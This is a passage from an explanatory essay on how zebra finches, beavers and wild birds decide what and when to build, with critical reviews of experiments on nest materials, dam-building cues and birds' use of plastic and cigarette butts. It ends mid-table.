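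Seven males instead piled string up to the top of the cage, in some cases 39 cm above the floor, and used the cage's roof as the nest's roof. These towers took an average of 986 pieces, compared with 590 for the nests with string roofs. Perhaps a male's evaluator registers whether there is cover over the nest, whatever provides it, which would also explain why wild males in cavities can skip the outer shell. Or these males may just have kept adding string until something stopped them.

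#### An evaluator for building

The males changed their preferences after only 100 pieces, about half of what the quickest builder needed for a roof. They must therefore have judged the string by something they noticed while building, such as whether a piece stayed in place or how many trips they were making for little result, rather than by the finished nest. Bailey and colleagues suggest that finches choose material by how much effort it takes to build an adequate nest with it.

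An evaluator of this kind would be useful with materials the species has never met. Genes would only need to make progress rewarding, without specifying grass or even stiffness, and a male could then learn which available material gave him the most progress. This is close to the possibility that genes specify how a nest should feel, except that the feedback comes during building as well as at the end.

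The evidence does not show that stiffness was the property that mattered. The stiff string was polished cotton and the flexible string unpolished, so they probably differed in grip too. Bailey and colleagues argue that a difference in colour or smell would not have made preferences depend on building experience. This is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to grip, which a bird would also discover by building.

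Zebra finches may also have an innate preference for stiff material. Before they built their first nests, the sons chose stiff string 84 per cent of the time, whichever kind they had grown up with. But they had already had weeks with string and nest-boxes, and Bailey and colleagues accept that they could have learned the preference from this experience. Sons did not resemble their fathers in how strongly they preferred stiff string, nor did brothers resemble each other. This is evidence against inherited differences between males, but it does not settle whether the preference itself is innate, because families would not differ if every male inherited the same preference.

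It is also unclear whether the evaluator leads finches to the string that is better for their chicks. Most pairs raised young in nests made entirely of string, fledging 59 chicks in all, so string worked well enough in a heated room without predators. Males later preferred stiff string about equally whether they had raised chicks (88 per cent) or failed to (92 per cent). *Effects of the social and physical environment on avian nest construction* (2019), a University of St Andrews thesis, reports that more chicks fledged from nests with fewer pieces of stiff string, or with more pieces of flexible string. Healy (2025), in *Demonstrating the reproductive consequences of cognition*, writes instead that finches fledged fewer chicks when they used more of the "costly" material. If that means flexible string, which took more pieces to roof a nest, the two accounts conflict. These findings are also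 correlations, and a nest that is easy to build may not be the safest for chicks.

### Learning from a brood

A bird could also learn from what happens to its eggs. Healy describes a 2011 experiment in which she and Felicity Muth tested whether males preferred green or brown material, then gave some of them the other colour. Pairs that raised chicks in a nest of the colour the male had disliked preferred that colour afterwards, while pairs that lost their brood kept their original preference. The colour presumably had no effect on the chicks, so the successful birds had learned from a coincidence.

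Camacho-Alpízar, Eckersley and colleagues, in *If it ain’t broke don’t fix it* (2021), used materials that differed in more than colour. Twenty-seven pairs with no building experience each built a nest from coconut fibre. Fourteen of them raised their young. The researchers took the other thirteen pairs' eggs seven days after incubation began, to imitate predation. They left each empty nest in place for as long as a successful pair had its nest, so that both groups spent equal time with the fibre.

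For the second nest, every pair could choose between coconut fibre and white cotton string. The researchers measured how much of the first batch of each material a pair used. The typical successful pair used all of its fibre and 43 per cent of its string. The typical unsuccessful pair used 72 per cent of its fibre and 46 per cent of its string. With only thirteen pairs, that gap could be due to chance, so the common summary that unsuccessful pairs used the two materials "equally" is a little too strong.

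The University of Alberta's announcement also says that less successful birds "will try something new", which is misleading. Both groups used similar amounts of string, averaging 90 pieces in the successful pairs and 103 in the others. The pairs that had lost their eggs used less fibre, so their nests were smaller. The experiment also didn't measure the birds' initial preference for either material. All the birds had handled orange and pink jute string for about a week between their two nests, so they were already familiar with string, though not with white string.

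#### Why a lost brood is poor feedback

A person took the eggs and would have taken them from a nest of any material, so the fibre did not cause the loss. If the finches used less fibre because they had lost the eggs, they were wrongly blaming the fibre, although the same response might be sensible for a bird whose nest had fallen apart.

A finch has little chance of telling these cases apart. It gets one result per brood, weeks after most of the decisions that might have affected it, and the choice of material is only one of those decisions. Failure can be more informative than success, though. Suppose that a pair has even odds of having picked a good material, and that pairs raise a brood 80 per cent of the time with good material and 40 per cent of the time with bad. The chance that the material was good then rises from 50 to 67 per cent after a success and falls to 25 per cent after a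 failure.

If a predator also takes half of all nests at random, a success still raises the chance to 67 per cent, because the predator halves both success rates. A failure now lowers it only to 43 per cent, because many failures have nothing to do with the material. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any predator that takes nests regardless of material. So where predators take many nests, a bird should reuse whatever worked and treat a loss as weak evidence against the material. Muth and Healy's finches behaved like this. Camacho-Alpízar and colleagues' finches did so only in part, if losing their eggs was what made them use less fibre.

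The result of a brood is a more useful guide to building the next nest when the nest affects that result. In *It’s not all about temperature*, finches built their first nests from string in rooms at 14 or 30 °C. Healy reports that those in the cold room used more string, and that pairs using more string at either temperature had warmer nests and were more likely to produce live young. The researchers then moved some of the birds to the other temperature. Pairs that had failed used more string for their second nest, a change in the right direction. Pairs that had succeeded used the same amount as before, whatever the temperature of the room.

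Birds without building experience matched their nests to the temperature, but birds that had bred successfully did not. A pair that had raised chicks in a thin nest at 30 °C would build another thin nest at 14 °C. Learning made their nest building less sensitive to a change in conditions, and an inexperienced pair might have coped better.

The failed pairs in this experiment used more material the next time, whereas the pairs whose eggs Camacho-Alpízar and colleagues removed built smaller nests than successful pairs did. That team suggests that birds may respond differently to predation than to other kinds of failure. That is possible, but the two experiments also differed in what the birds received, and neither tested the idea directly.

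Wild birds vary in how they respond to breeding success and failure. *Previous reproductive success informs nest building decisions* reports that blue tits that had fledged young added insulating material to their next nest at about the same rate as before. Some that had failed changed their rate, and those that did were then more likely to fledge young. Mountain chickadees, which are closely related, did not change the size of their nests after success or failure. Healy warns that a nest's final height may be too crude a measure to show what a bird changed while building.

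### Learning from other finches

By watching others, a finch can get some of the benefit of their experience without risking a brood of its own. Guillette, Scott and Healy (2016), in *Social learning in nest-building birds*, let first-time builders watch another male build with material in a colour they disliked. The watchers switched to the builder's colour only if they knew him. Breen, Bonneaud and colleagues (2019), in *Social learning about construction behaviour via an artefact*, found that males lost their original colour preference after seeing only a finished nest in their less favoured colour, without its builder.

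Growing up with an adult also affects which nest material a finch prefers. *Juvenile socio-ecological environment shapes material technology in nest-building birds*, a 2020 study led by Alexis Breen, varied whether young finches had an unrelated adult with them and whether they had material of one colour. Of those that had both, 75 per cent preferred that colour for their first nest over the colour of the nest they had hatched in and over a new colour. The University of Alberta's *Early experiences determine how birds build their first nest* reports that most birds preferred the material they had grown up with only if an adult had also been present.

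*Juvenile socio-ecological environment shapes material technology in nest-building birds* (2020) found that the effect did not seem to be explained by how long either the adult or the young birds handled the material, which suggests that the young birds may not have copied the adult's handling. The adult's presence may have been enough, perhaps because it marked the surroundings as safe or normal.

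Finches that grew up with neither an adult nor material took about four times as long to start their first nest and nearly three times as long to finish it. As with the cichlids that had never seen a shell, the slow start could reflect wariness as much as a lack of skill.

#### When finches copy

An animal might do best to copy others only when its own way of doing things has gone badly. Tristan Eckersley's master's thesis, *Does success matter?* (2021), tested this using pairs that had either raised chicks or had their eggs removed by the experimenter. Each pair then watched another pair build with a colour that the watching male liked less. Neither group copied the other pair's choice of colour.

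In *Dynamic strategic social learning in nest-building zebra finches and its generalizability*, Breen, Eckersley and colleagues (2025) varied both the quality of the material males first built with and the outcome of breeding. Males that had worked with low-quality material were more likely to choose the material they had seen another bird use, especially for their first piece. This fits Eckersley's result, since bad material gives a male a reason to look for a different one, while missing eggs do not.

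The researchers also built a cognitive model, a set of equations in which hidden quantities determine what a male learns and chooses. They estimated four of these quantities from the birds' actual choices, two for learning from one's own experience and two for the influence of other birds. Simulated finches with the estimated values behaved roughly as the real ones had. This is some support for the model, but not a severe test, because the values came from those same birds.

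In further simulations, Breen, Eckersley and their colleagues changed how rewarding the materials were. Payoffs had more effect than dissatisfaction on how much the simulated finches used the material they had seen, although copying did not increase in proportion to the rewards. A male that appears to copy because he is dissatisfied may therefore be responding to how rewarding each material is. The researchers call these simulations exploratory, and the prediction would need to be tested by giving real finches the new payoffs before anyone could rely on it.

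Self and colleagues tested whether males copy the string colour that most of their neighbours use. They measured how strongly each of 77 first-time builders preferred blue or yellow string, then housed him and his mate for 35 hours of daylight between four pairs sitting on eggs. The number of those pairs whose nests were in the colour he liked less ranged from none to all four. Males with weak preferences tended to build with the majority's colour, but males with strong preferences did not. Some males touched the majority's colour first and then built with their own favourite, so they had noticed what the others used.

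Copying could spread a new material through a population faster than each bird could discover it alone, but it could spread a harmful material just as fast, particularly if the harm is too rare for most builders to see. The colours in these experiments were harmless and, as far as anyone knows, useless, so copying is easy to detect but the results can't show whether it helps the birds.

#### Traditions in sparrow weavers

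If birds copy one another for long enough, groups may develop their own ways of building. The best candidate so far is the white-browed sparrow weaver, which lives in groups in southern Africa. In the Kalahari, a group builds nests for breeding and also fills a tree with grass roosts, each with a separate entrance and exit. Fieldwork suggests that groups differ in the structures they build. Maria Cristina Tello-Ramos, who did the research, says in *When birds build nests, they're also building a culture* (The Public's Radio), "It might be that we're seeing a tradition."

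The caution is appropriate because members of a group may build alike if they are related, similar in size, or share the same trees and weather. They also live among older structures and might copy those without watching anyone build. A good test would be to move young birds to a group with a different style, in similar trees to control for the surroundings. If they built like their new companions, genes could not be the main cause.

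### Wanting a nest and knowing how to build one

The announcement of the coconut-fibre experiment, *Zebra finches choose nest materials based on past experience, new research shows* (2021), describes nest building as "a behavior based on learning and past experiences". Lauren Guillette, who supervised the work, was objecting to the widespread view that birds' nest building is entirely pre-programmed, and the finches' behaviour does refute that view. Experience changed which colour they chose, how stiff a string they preferred, how much material they used and how quickly they finished. In the coconut-fibre experiment, the finches took an average of six and a half days to build their first nests and four and a half to build their second, regardless of how the first brood had fared.

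But the finches did not have to learn to want a nest. When the researchers put pairs in cages with a box or cup and building material, nearly all the males built. Of Bailey's 30 young males, 28 carried at least ten pieces to the box within the time allowed. Even finches raised without adult company or material eventually built, much as weaverbirds reared without grass did. They may have learned something from sitting in a nest as chicks, but it is harder to see how that would teach them to collect material as adults.

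Hormones also affect the motivation to build. *Bird nest building* (Healy, Tello-Ramos and Hébert, 2023) describes experiments in which castrated male ring doves stopped building and started again when they received testosterone, even when it went only to the preoptic area. Testosterone could not have taught the doves about twigs, but it could in principle have revived a motivation they had learned earlier, so the result is consistent with an innate drive but does not prove one.

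Zebra finches probably have an innate drive to build and learn much of how to satisfy it. The evaluator seems to have an innate core that registers how the work is going, and the bird learns to associate these evaluations with particular materials. Those preferences then change further with the bird's success in raising a brood and the choices of other birds. Finches could therefore raise chicks in string nests, but they also learned from the colour of a nest, which was irrelevant, and kept using an amount of material that had suited a different temperature.

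It remains unclear how a male knows when a nest is good enough, a question Healy, Tello-Ramos and Hébert also raise. His mate may supply part of the answer. *Nest building as a missing piece in biparental care* notes that most data concern which material males collect and prefer, and few concern building by females. It reports that males held material more often while the female was in the nest. If her behaviour keeps him building and her first egg makes him stop, then the drive depends partly on another bird to judge the nest and to end the building, and experiments that count only the male's choices of string will miss her influence.

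## Beavers and the sound of running water

A male finch can see and touch his whole nest while he builds it. A beaver building a dam changes the depth of an entire pond, so it needs some sign at the dam of whether the work is succeeding. The usual candidate is the sound of running water.

Beavers are clumsy on land and depend on water for safety. Żurowski (1992) writes in *Building activity of beavers* that beavers surprised by people on land always made for water and never looked for a hiding place on the bank. A dam floods more ground, so the beavers can swim to trees they would otherwise have to walk to. It also protects the lodge, the dome of branches and mud where a family lives. The entrance tunnel opens underwater, and Richard explains in *Le gite du castor du Rhone (Castor fiber)* that a predator can get in if the water level falls. Where ponds freeze, beavers sink bundles of branches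 beside the lodge in autumn and live on the bark through the winter, which also requires a certain depth of water.

Water running through a gap in a dam makes a noise that is loudest at the gap, while still water is quiet. A beaver that heaped mud and branches wherever it heard running water, and stopped when it no longer heard any, would repair most leaks without understanding anything about ponds. It could also do this in the dark, which is useful to an animal that works at night. Under this rule, sound and silence are both proxies for the depth of water around the lodge.

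### Wilsson's loudspeakers

Most of what people say about beavers and sound goes back to Lars Wilsson, a Swedish zoologist who raised European beavers in captivity and published a monograph on them in 1971. According to Żurowski's summary of the monograph, Wilsson treated sound as one of several influences on building, which peaks in autumn and also depends on pregnancy and the presence of young. Water that rises into a burrow and floods the nest gives the beaver an impulse to build a lodge. Building the lodge then arouses an impulse to build a dam, which the sound of flowing water strengthens.

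Popular accounts of Wilsson's loudspeaker tests disagree on the details. Gizmodo's *How to manipulate a beaver*, Mental Floss' *The Sound of Running Water Puts Beavers in the Mood to Build* and Britannica (2024) all report that his beavers built over a speaker that played the sound of water. Gizmodo adds that what they built typically wasn't a dam, while Mental Floss describes a dam on a dry concrete floor. Gizmodo and Mental Floss also mention a transparent pipe that carried water away silently, but one places it in the beavers' burrows and the other in their dam.

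These differences affect what the tests show. A silent leak in a dam drains the beaver's pond if the beaver ignores it, but a pipe through a burrow might not threaten anything. And if the beavers only piled material on the speaker, the sound set off something more general than dam building. The popular accounts are reasonable evidence that recorded water can start beavers building where there is no water to hold back, but not of much more. This behaviour would make some sense if the beavers were following the rule about noise, because enough mud will muffle a loudspeaker as well as a leak.

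The same two articles report that young beavers raised apart from their parents built dams once Wilsson released them into running water. According to Mental Floss, their first dams were "near perfect". It is plausible that they built dams, since rats and cichlids with no experience of building materials also built. It is harder to believe that the first dams were near perfect, because the rats and cichlids were clumsy at first, and Richard observed that beavers begin a structure with a period of poorly coordinated activity before their work suddenly becomes quick and organised.

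### One beaver that avoided the noise

In nature, flowing water combines sound, current and a falling level. Hartman (1975), in *Analysis of Conditions Leading to the Regulation of Water Flow*, investigated which of these affected one young beaver. Hartman recorded the animal's activity in and out of an experimental pond and compared it with the water level, temperature, flow, time of day and surrounding sounds. The beaver did not respond systematically to changes in water level, but it made great efforts to avoid flowing water. When Hartman separated the flow from its noise, the beaver avoided changes in sound generally and the sounds of flowing water in particular.

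Water level is more closely related to a dam's purpose than anything else Hartman measured. A beaver that responded to drops in water level would react to a silent leak as readily as to a noisy one, but this beaver apparently didn't use water level that way.

Hartman's experiment used only one beaver, and it was young. Beavers usually stay with their parents until they are about two, in a pond the adults maintain, so a young beaver may have little reason to pay attention to the water level. It is also unclear what "avoided" means, since a beaver could avoid the sound of water by blocking the flow or by going somewhere else. Żurowski says Hartman's beaver fled to a safer den when it heard the unfamiliar sounds, and that they never provoked any building. If so, the experiment shows that the noise of water can bother a beaver when no water is flowing, and it is closer to evidence against the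 idea that the noise makes beavers build, though it is often taken as evidence for it.

### Dams on quiet water

Żurowski observed where beavers built dams without any recordings being played. Between 1974 and 1985, conservationists released European beavers in two lake districts of northern Poland, where the species had been absent for centuries. Żurowski checked every occupied site at least twice a year until 1990. The beavers built 27 dams at 17 sites. Eighteen of the dams were on drainage ditches and the rest were on small rivers.

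The water ran fast enough over stones to make a distinct noise at only one of the 17 sites. Beavers repeatedly tried to build near that spot in autumn, but anglers destroyed what they built. Everywhere else the flow was very slow, and a person could not hear it unless a dam had already been there. Żurowski also found many noisy places along the river Krutynia, where branches and other obstacles lay in the current. Several groups of beavers lived on the river, but Żurowski found no dams at these places. The Krutynia is more than a metre deep and willows grow thickly on its banks, so the beavers already had what a dam would have given them.

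Beavers may hear better than people, and they can presumably feel a current too slow to hear, so the beavers at the ditches may still have been responding to something in the water. The Krutynia is stronger evidence, because there should have been dams along it if the sound of running water were enough to make a beaver build.

Żurowski thought that beavers built mainly for safety. At five sites, new dams seemed to give them protected access to winter food. On a forest brook called Blankowa Struga, for example, beavers from two sites used up the trees near their ponds, then built more dams a few dozen metres downstream, which flooded the way to uncut trees. At one of the sites, spring floods kept washing out the extra dam. The beavers rebuilt it three times, twice in a different place, which suggests they were not just plugging a hole.

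On this view, beavers mostly use the sound to detect damage to an existing dam. That would explain why noise can seem to have a strong effect in captivity but a weak one along the Krutynia. It also fits Wilsson's own description, in which sound strengthens an impulse that something else has aroused. It does not explain what cue leads a beaver to dam a silent ditch. Shallow water is an obvious possibility, but Żurowski inferred that motive from the dams' locations and effects, and did not test how beavers respond to changes in depth.

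### Heaping as an answer to everything

Richard, a zoologist at the French research agency CNRS, kept beavers from the Rhône in a park near Paris and watched them for years. In February 1960 he tried to light the inside of their lodge very faintly through an observation hatch. In response, the beavers built a sort of small dam, with branches and a coating of mud, on the bank near the hatch, where they could neither hear running water nor feel a current. The dam did not stop Richard from opening the hatch, so the beavers piled the materials upright against the hatch, as they would for a lodge, and plastered them with mud.

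When Richard tried twice more to light the lodge, the beavers cut the electric cables outside, although they had almost never touched the park's many other cables in ten years. After he reconnected the light, they packed mud around the bulb.

Richard concluded that a stimulus such as sound only guides building, and that the beaver can rely on another sense when the usual one detects nothing. He thought the beaver has some knowledge of what it needs and a plan for the finished structure. The dam by the hatch shows that beavers can make something like a dam without running water. It is weaker evidence of a plan, because a wall of branches on a dry bank was no use against a lamp. Richard said that the animal had done what it knew how to do, apparently without connecting the means with the need.

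Richard's other observations suggest a simpler account. Beavers heaped wood, plant debris and mud around many things that troubled or puzzled them, including the feet of a visitor who crouched silently in their territory and a puzzle box they couldn't open. The heap didn't help them open the box. They also built a mound of mud around a tree that Richard had protected with more than a metre of wire netting. They built a ramp three metres high below a man-made dam that they could neither climb nor go around. The ramp let them get past the dam, and they maintained it for several years.

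Beavers seem to respond first by piling material against whatever is wrong, then continue or rearrange the pile depending on what happens. This makes their methods flexible. Richard found lodges built of reeds where wood was scarce, and a large lodge in the cellar of a disused mill. Rhône beavers don't store winter food in the south, where the water doesn't freeze, but those that Richard moved to Paris began storing it in November, before they had experienced the frost there.

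The triggers look less flexible, but they are not completely fixed. Wilsson wrote that a hole in the wall of a lodge always sets off building. Richard replied that beavers leave the air hole at the top open, and even adjust its width with pieces of wood, so their response to a hole depends on where it is. A nursing mother is also quick to close a hole that other beavers might tolerate. The effect of the sound of water could also depend on circumstances, such as the season, the state of the pond and whether the beaver has a dam to look after.

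### Dams in the hallway

Hand-reared orphans also show this flexibility in people's houses. Upworthy's *Watch a rescued beaver meticulously build an indoor 'dam'* describes a video of a female called Sawyer gathering soft toys, blankets, wrapping paper and Christmas decorations and stacking them across a hallway. My Modern Met's *Rescued Baby Beaver Keeps Building “Dams” With Random Objects From Rescuer’s House* reports that another orphan, Beave, built indoors with pillows, shoes and toilet plungers.

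Beavers' building behavior carried over to these materials with little trouble. A beaver can drag and push a stuffed animal much as it would a branch, and the resulting pile blocks a hallway. But the pile doesn't hold back water or protect the beaver from predators, so it no longer serves the function of a dam. The finches' string nests still served their function, since most pairs raised chicks in them.

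These are anecdotes, and nobody controlled what the animals had experienced. Sawyer appears to be the beaver in Laughing Squid's *Rescued Baby Beaver Builds Festive Indoor Dam*, which says that she spent most of her time outdoors with other orphans and came in for enrichment, so she may have practised with sticks or copied her companions. Beave's case is a little more informative. TVOvermind's *Baby Beaver Gets Rescued, Ends Up Building ‘Dams’ In Rescuer’s Home* quotes his carer as saying that he built with household objects nearly every evening but had "not yet started outside or in water". When she cleared the pile away, he rebuilt it. He evidently did not need to have built a working dam, or to be near a stream, to start building.

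These piles may not be dams. Richard noticed that a beaver left alone in a room retreats to the tightest corner and surrounds itself with a wall of linen, clothes or shredded wood. He attributed this to a need for contact on all sides, which many burrowing animals share. A wall of toys across a hallway might be an example of that behaviour, or of the general heaping response, and people might see it as a dam mainly because a beaver built it.

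### Letting the water out quietly

Beavers also block culverts, the pipes that carry streams under roads. The US Forest Service attributes this to the rapid flow and noise of the water. The road embankment already forms most of a dam, so a small plug in the culvert creates a large pond. The drive thus works well for the beaver under these new conditions, although the flooded road is a problem for people.

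Engineers have responded with devices that hide the flow. *Solving Beaver Flooding Problems through the Use of Water Flow Control Devices* (Simon, 2006) describes how to install one in a free-standing dam. A worker opens the dam and lays a plastic pipe through it at the desired water level. The pipe's upstream end sits at least six metres from the dam, because beavers look for leaks at the dam itself. A cap on that end has a notch cut in its underside, so that water enters from below without noise or noticeable suction. A wire cage keeps beavers from blocking it. At a culvert, a triangular or trapezoidal fence keeps beavers back from the opening. Its sides run at awkward angles to the stream, whereas beavers tend to build straight across a current.

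Simon reports results from 482 sites, nearly all in Massachusetts, that the company Beaver Solutions managed between 1998 and 2005. Success meant that the customer's original problem had gone away completely.

| Method | Sites with known results | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Angled fence at a culvert, with or without a pipe | 227 | 97% |
| Pipe through a free-standing dam | 156 | 87% |
| Cylindrical fence at a culvert | 30 | 60% |
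| Trapping alone | 51 | 16% |

The company that installed the devices collected these figures, and it maintained 30 to 40 per cent of the sites under annual contracts. The comparison with trapping is also unfair, because the company chose trapping where the terrain made devices impractical or the owner would not accept beavers. Still, a separate telephone survey of 36 customers of an animal welfare group, covering 54 devices, found a similar failure rate of 11 per cent.

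The devices clearly work in most cases, but this doesn't show that they work because they are quiet. The cages and fences would stop a beaver from blocking the water even if it knew where the water was going. Comparing quiet pipes with noisy ones behind the same kind of cage would separate the two effects.

Of the 21 pipes that failed in free-standing dams, 11 failed because beavers built a new dam. They may have heard water running somewhere else or noticed that the pond was too shallow. The company evidently expected a large drop in water level to cause trouble, because at eight sites where the water had to fall by more than a foot, it first trapped the beavers to prevent them from damming downstream. Richard had pointed out that a beaver resting in its lodge sits beside the hole where the entrance tunnel comes up, and can check the water level there at any time. It can therefore notice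 the pond falling even if a silent pipe keeps it from detecting the leak at the dam.

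## Wild birds that build with plastic, hair and cigarette butts

Most of the zebra finches that nested in string raised chicks, but they lived in a heated room, and a researcher had cut the string into 15 cm pieces. Wild birds pick from whatever people have dropped and face parasites, predators and weather, so their nests are a harder test of whether the drive to build still performs its function when the material is man-made.

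For *Anthropogenic nest material use in a global sample of birds*, Sheard, Stott and colleagues (2024) collected nest descriptions for 6,147 species from three reference works. The descriptions mentioned man-made material for 291 species (4.7 per cent) and plastic for 92. The true figures are probably higher, because the descriptions vary in completeness and species with more published research were more likely to have man-made material recorded.

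The habit is very common in some of these species. White storks build large stick nests lined with grass, often near farms and villages. *A death trap in the nest* (Heinze, Acácio and colleagues, 2025) reports man-made items in 91 per cent of 568 stork nests photographed in southern Portugal. *The prevalence of anthropogenic nest materials differs between two distinct populations* (Jagiello, Dylewski and colleagues, 2023) reports them in 59 per cent of 49 nests in central Spain and 28 per cent of 205 nests in Poland. The Portuguese figure isn't quite comparable with the others, because Heinze and colleagues picked the photographs that showed the most rubbish. The difference between Spain and Poland is more trustworthy, because both figures come from the same method.

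### Taking what is there, and choosing

Birds may use rubbish simply because it is lying around. In Spain, storks were more likely to have man-made items in their nests where more of the surrounding land was built up. There was no such trend in Poland, but the Polish nests were all in similar farmland, so a trend would have been hard to detect.

In an earlier Polish survey, *Factors determining the occurrence of anthropogenic materials in nests*, Jagiello, Dylewski and colleagues (2018) counted the litter along four strips of ground around each stork nest. Nests with more litter nearby contained more of it, although the relationship was weak. They also cite a study of black-faced spoonbills, which put less rubbish in their nests when people supplied natural material. The spoonbill study is better evidence than a correlation that availability affects what birds build with, because people changed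 the supply and the nests changed too.

The Polish storks were still somewhat selective about litter. While they were raising chicks, plastic string made up 83 per cent of the litter on the ground but only 30 per cent of the litter in their nests. Plastic foil made up 8 per cent on the ground and 21 per cent in the nests. The significance tests appear to treat these percentages as counts of items, so the p-values mean little, but the difference for string is large.

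Pied flycatchers, small woodland birds that nest in holes, are selective about their nest materials. Briggs, Deeming and Mainwaring (2023), in *Plastic is a widely used and selectively chosen nesting material*, found man-made material in 35 per cent of 325 flycatcher nests in rural British woods. They then offered birds at one site two natural and two man-made materials, and the birds preferred one of each kind. Given four colours of plastic, the birds overwhelmingly took white and avoided orange, blue and yellow. A later field study, *Anthropogenic material in pied flycatcher Ficedula hypoleuca nest*, also reports that the birds used mostly white material, with some orange and little red, blue or yellow.

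So a flycatcher's standard for nest material doesn't seem to exclude plastic, but it does include colour. White might resemble feathers or pale dry grass, or it might be easier to see in a dark hole. Black kites, which are birds of prey, also put white plastic in their nests, where it may have a different function. According to *The role of cognition in nesting*, the plastic gives other kites reliable information about the owner's territory and fighting ability. If so, it could serve that purpose without keeping eggs warm.

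### Which species take up new materials

Sheard and colleagues compared 4,237 species with complete data, accounting for their shared ancestry. Species were more likely to have a record of using man-made material if they nested on artificial structures, lived in landscapes that people had altered more, or had a longer list of known nest materials. The habit was most common among desert species and rarest in tropical forests, as expected if birds turn to rubbish where plants are scarce.

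The link between using man-made materials and having a longer list of nest materials could mean that flexible builders adopt new materials more readily. But a species that people have watched more will also have a longer list. Sheard and colleagues tried to correct for this using the number of scientific articles on each species, which is a rough measure. Their count of materials also seems to include man-made ones, which would lengthen the list for any species that builds with string.

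*The role of cognition in nesting* presents the use of new nest materials as one of the best-known kinds of innovation, because a bird must suppress its usual response and overcome its caution about unfamiliar things. It describes an Australian study in which the three bird families that used man-made material most were known for thriving in cities, invading new regions, or both. This fits the idea that innovative birds use more new materials, but city birds also encounter more rubbish, and more people who might report what they do with it. Sheard and colleagues found no clear link between the use of man-made material and relative brain size, which some researchers associate with innovation. However, they had brain data for only 760 species and their estimate was in the expected direction, so they could have missed a modest link.

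A stork that lines its nest with twine may not be innovating. If its drive already covers anything long and bendable, that includes twine, and the bird doesn't have to suppress anything to use it. This would also explain why habitat predicts the behaviour better than brain size does.

Closely related species can inherit different preferences for nest materials. Husby and Slagsvold (2025), in *The Neophobia Hypothesis*, describe an experiment with blue tits, which add many feathers to their nests, and great tits, which use few. Birds raised by foster parents of the other species still built nests typical of their own. A species' history may therefore limit which new materials it will accept, even when all of them are available.

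### Cigarette butts and ticks

The best evidence that a man-made material can be useful in a wild nest comes from Mexico City, where house finches and house sparrows line their nests with fibres from cigarette butts. Monserrat Suárez-Rodríguez and coworkers measured the amount of cellulose acetate, the filter material, in each nest. Nests with more of it had fewer parasitic mites, Nature reported. To test whether the nicotine or just the texture of the fibres was responsible, they also put heated traps in 27 sparrow nests and 28 finch nests. *The role of cognition in nesting* attributes the effect to the toxic substances in smoked cigarettes.

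Birds might still collect cigarette butts only because the butts are soft. Suárez-Rodríguez and Macías Garcia tested whether parasites affect the collecting (*An experimental demonstration that house finches add cigarette butts*, 2017). Soon after the chicks hatched, the researchers replaced the linings of finch nests with brown felt. They then added live ticks to ten nests and dead ticks to ten others. At another twelve, they imitated the procedure without adding any ticks.

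Females with live ticks in their nests added more butt fibre than the birds in the other two groups. According to ZME Science, they added about 40 per cent more by weight than females with dead ticks. The dead ticks control for the disturbance and probably for the sight of a tick, so something that only a living tick does, such as biting, must have increased the collecting. Finches that had used more butts in their original lining also added more afterwards, which could reflect their past experience of parasites or a lasting difference between individuals.

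A drive like this may predate cigarettes. Some birds add aromatic plants to their nests, and *The design and function of birds' nests* reviews experiments on whether the plants control parasites. In blue tits, aromatic plants reduced the variety of bacteria on nestlings, but adding more of them did not reduce the number of blowflies. Another experiment found fewer fleas but more blackflies and midges in nests with added greenery, at least when young females had built them. Nicotine is also a plant's defence against insects, so a finch with an inherited tendency to fetch strong-smelling plants when something bites could extend it to butts without learning what they do. Alternatively, the finch could have learned that the biting stops when it adds butts. The tick experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities, as Why Evolution Is True's *A health benefit of cigarettes* (2017) points out.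 ZME Science's statement that the finches are "consciously" cleansing their nests goes well beyond the evidence.

Butts also seem to harm the birds. Suárez-Rodríguez and Macías Garcia (2014), in *There is no such a thing as a free cigarette*, found that finch nests with a higher proportion of butts had better hatching and fledging success, and chicks with stronger immune responses. But the chicks' blood cells also showed more signs of genetic damage. Butts contain hundreds of potentially harmful substances, including nicotine. The researchers did not follow the chicks after they left the nest, so it is unclear from these results whether the damage outweighs the benefit.

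### Spikes, spoons and feathers

Corvids, the family that includes crows and magpies, sometimes build with wire, netting and the metal spikes that people fix to buildings to keep birds away. Husby and Slagsvold cite a 2023 report by Hiemstra and coworkers on nests made from these spikes. Magpies often roof their nests with thorny twigs, so the spikes might help keep predators out. Or the birds may use them just because they are stiff, stick-like and easy to find in a city. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing how often predators rob nests with and without spikes.

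Husby and Slagsvold propose that odd objects could also protect a nest by scaring corvids, which rob many nests but are unusually *neophobic*, meaning wary of things they have not met before. A bird that had got used to an object could bring it to its nest, where it could frighten off a magpie still wary of it.

They tested this in Norway by making sets of three nests on open ground, less than a metre apart, with the same number of quail eggs in each. In each set, one nest had 10 to 15 white hen feathers, one had a shiny teaspoon, and one had no decoration. A camera took a photograph every minute. They ran 78 trials in magpie territories and 60 with ravens at a landfill site. In another 15 trials around the landfill, foxes, and in one case a pine marten, got to the eggs first.

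| Predator | Plain nest robbed first | Feather nest robbed first | Teaspoon nest robbed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpies | 62% | 22% | 16% |
| Ravens | 61% | 5% | 34% |
| Mammals | 20% | 27% | 53% |

If the decorations had made no difference, each nest would have come first about a third of the time. Magpies clearly avoided the spoon. Ravens started with it about as often as expected by chance, although they tended to reach it later than the plain nest. Husby and Slagsvold suggest that the ravens had become used to metal and plastic at the landfill, where spoons were common. The mammals showed no sign of fear, but one fox may have robbed several sets.

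This is good evidence that corvids are wary of strange objects in a nest, but much weaker evidence that decorating a nest saves eggs. Predators eventually robbed almost all the nests, and typically robbed the second two minutes after the first. A magpie that had just robbed a plain nest safely may have been less afraid of the decorated nests nearby, so the delay might be longer at a nest on its own. But real decorations can make a nest easier to find. In a city population of clay-coloured thrushes, nests with exposed man-made material survived less well. Any protection that depends on novelty should also fade as predators get used to the material.

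### Entangled nestlings

The clearest harm is entanglement. Townsend and Barker (2014), in *Plastic and the Nest Entanglement of Urban and Agricultural Crows*, followed 106 American crow nests in and around Davis, California, and took 54 of them apart after the breeding attempts had ended. Of these 54, 85.2 per cent contained man-made material, including string, twine, plastic tape, balloon ribbon and wire, with an average total length of nearly three metres.

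Eleven of 195 nestlings (5.6 per cent) were entangled. The researchers freed those still alive, but most already had injuries, such as constricted leg bones or malformed toes, and none of the eleven fledged. Each extra metre of material multiplied a nestling's odds of entanglement by about 7.5, but that analysis included only 64 nestlings, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from less than 2 to about 40. Farmland nests contained more than twice the length of material in urban nests.

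How many cases researchers find depends a great deal on when they look.

| Birds | Nests with man-made material | Nestlings entangled | When researchers checked the nestlings |
|---|---|---|---|
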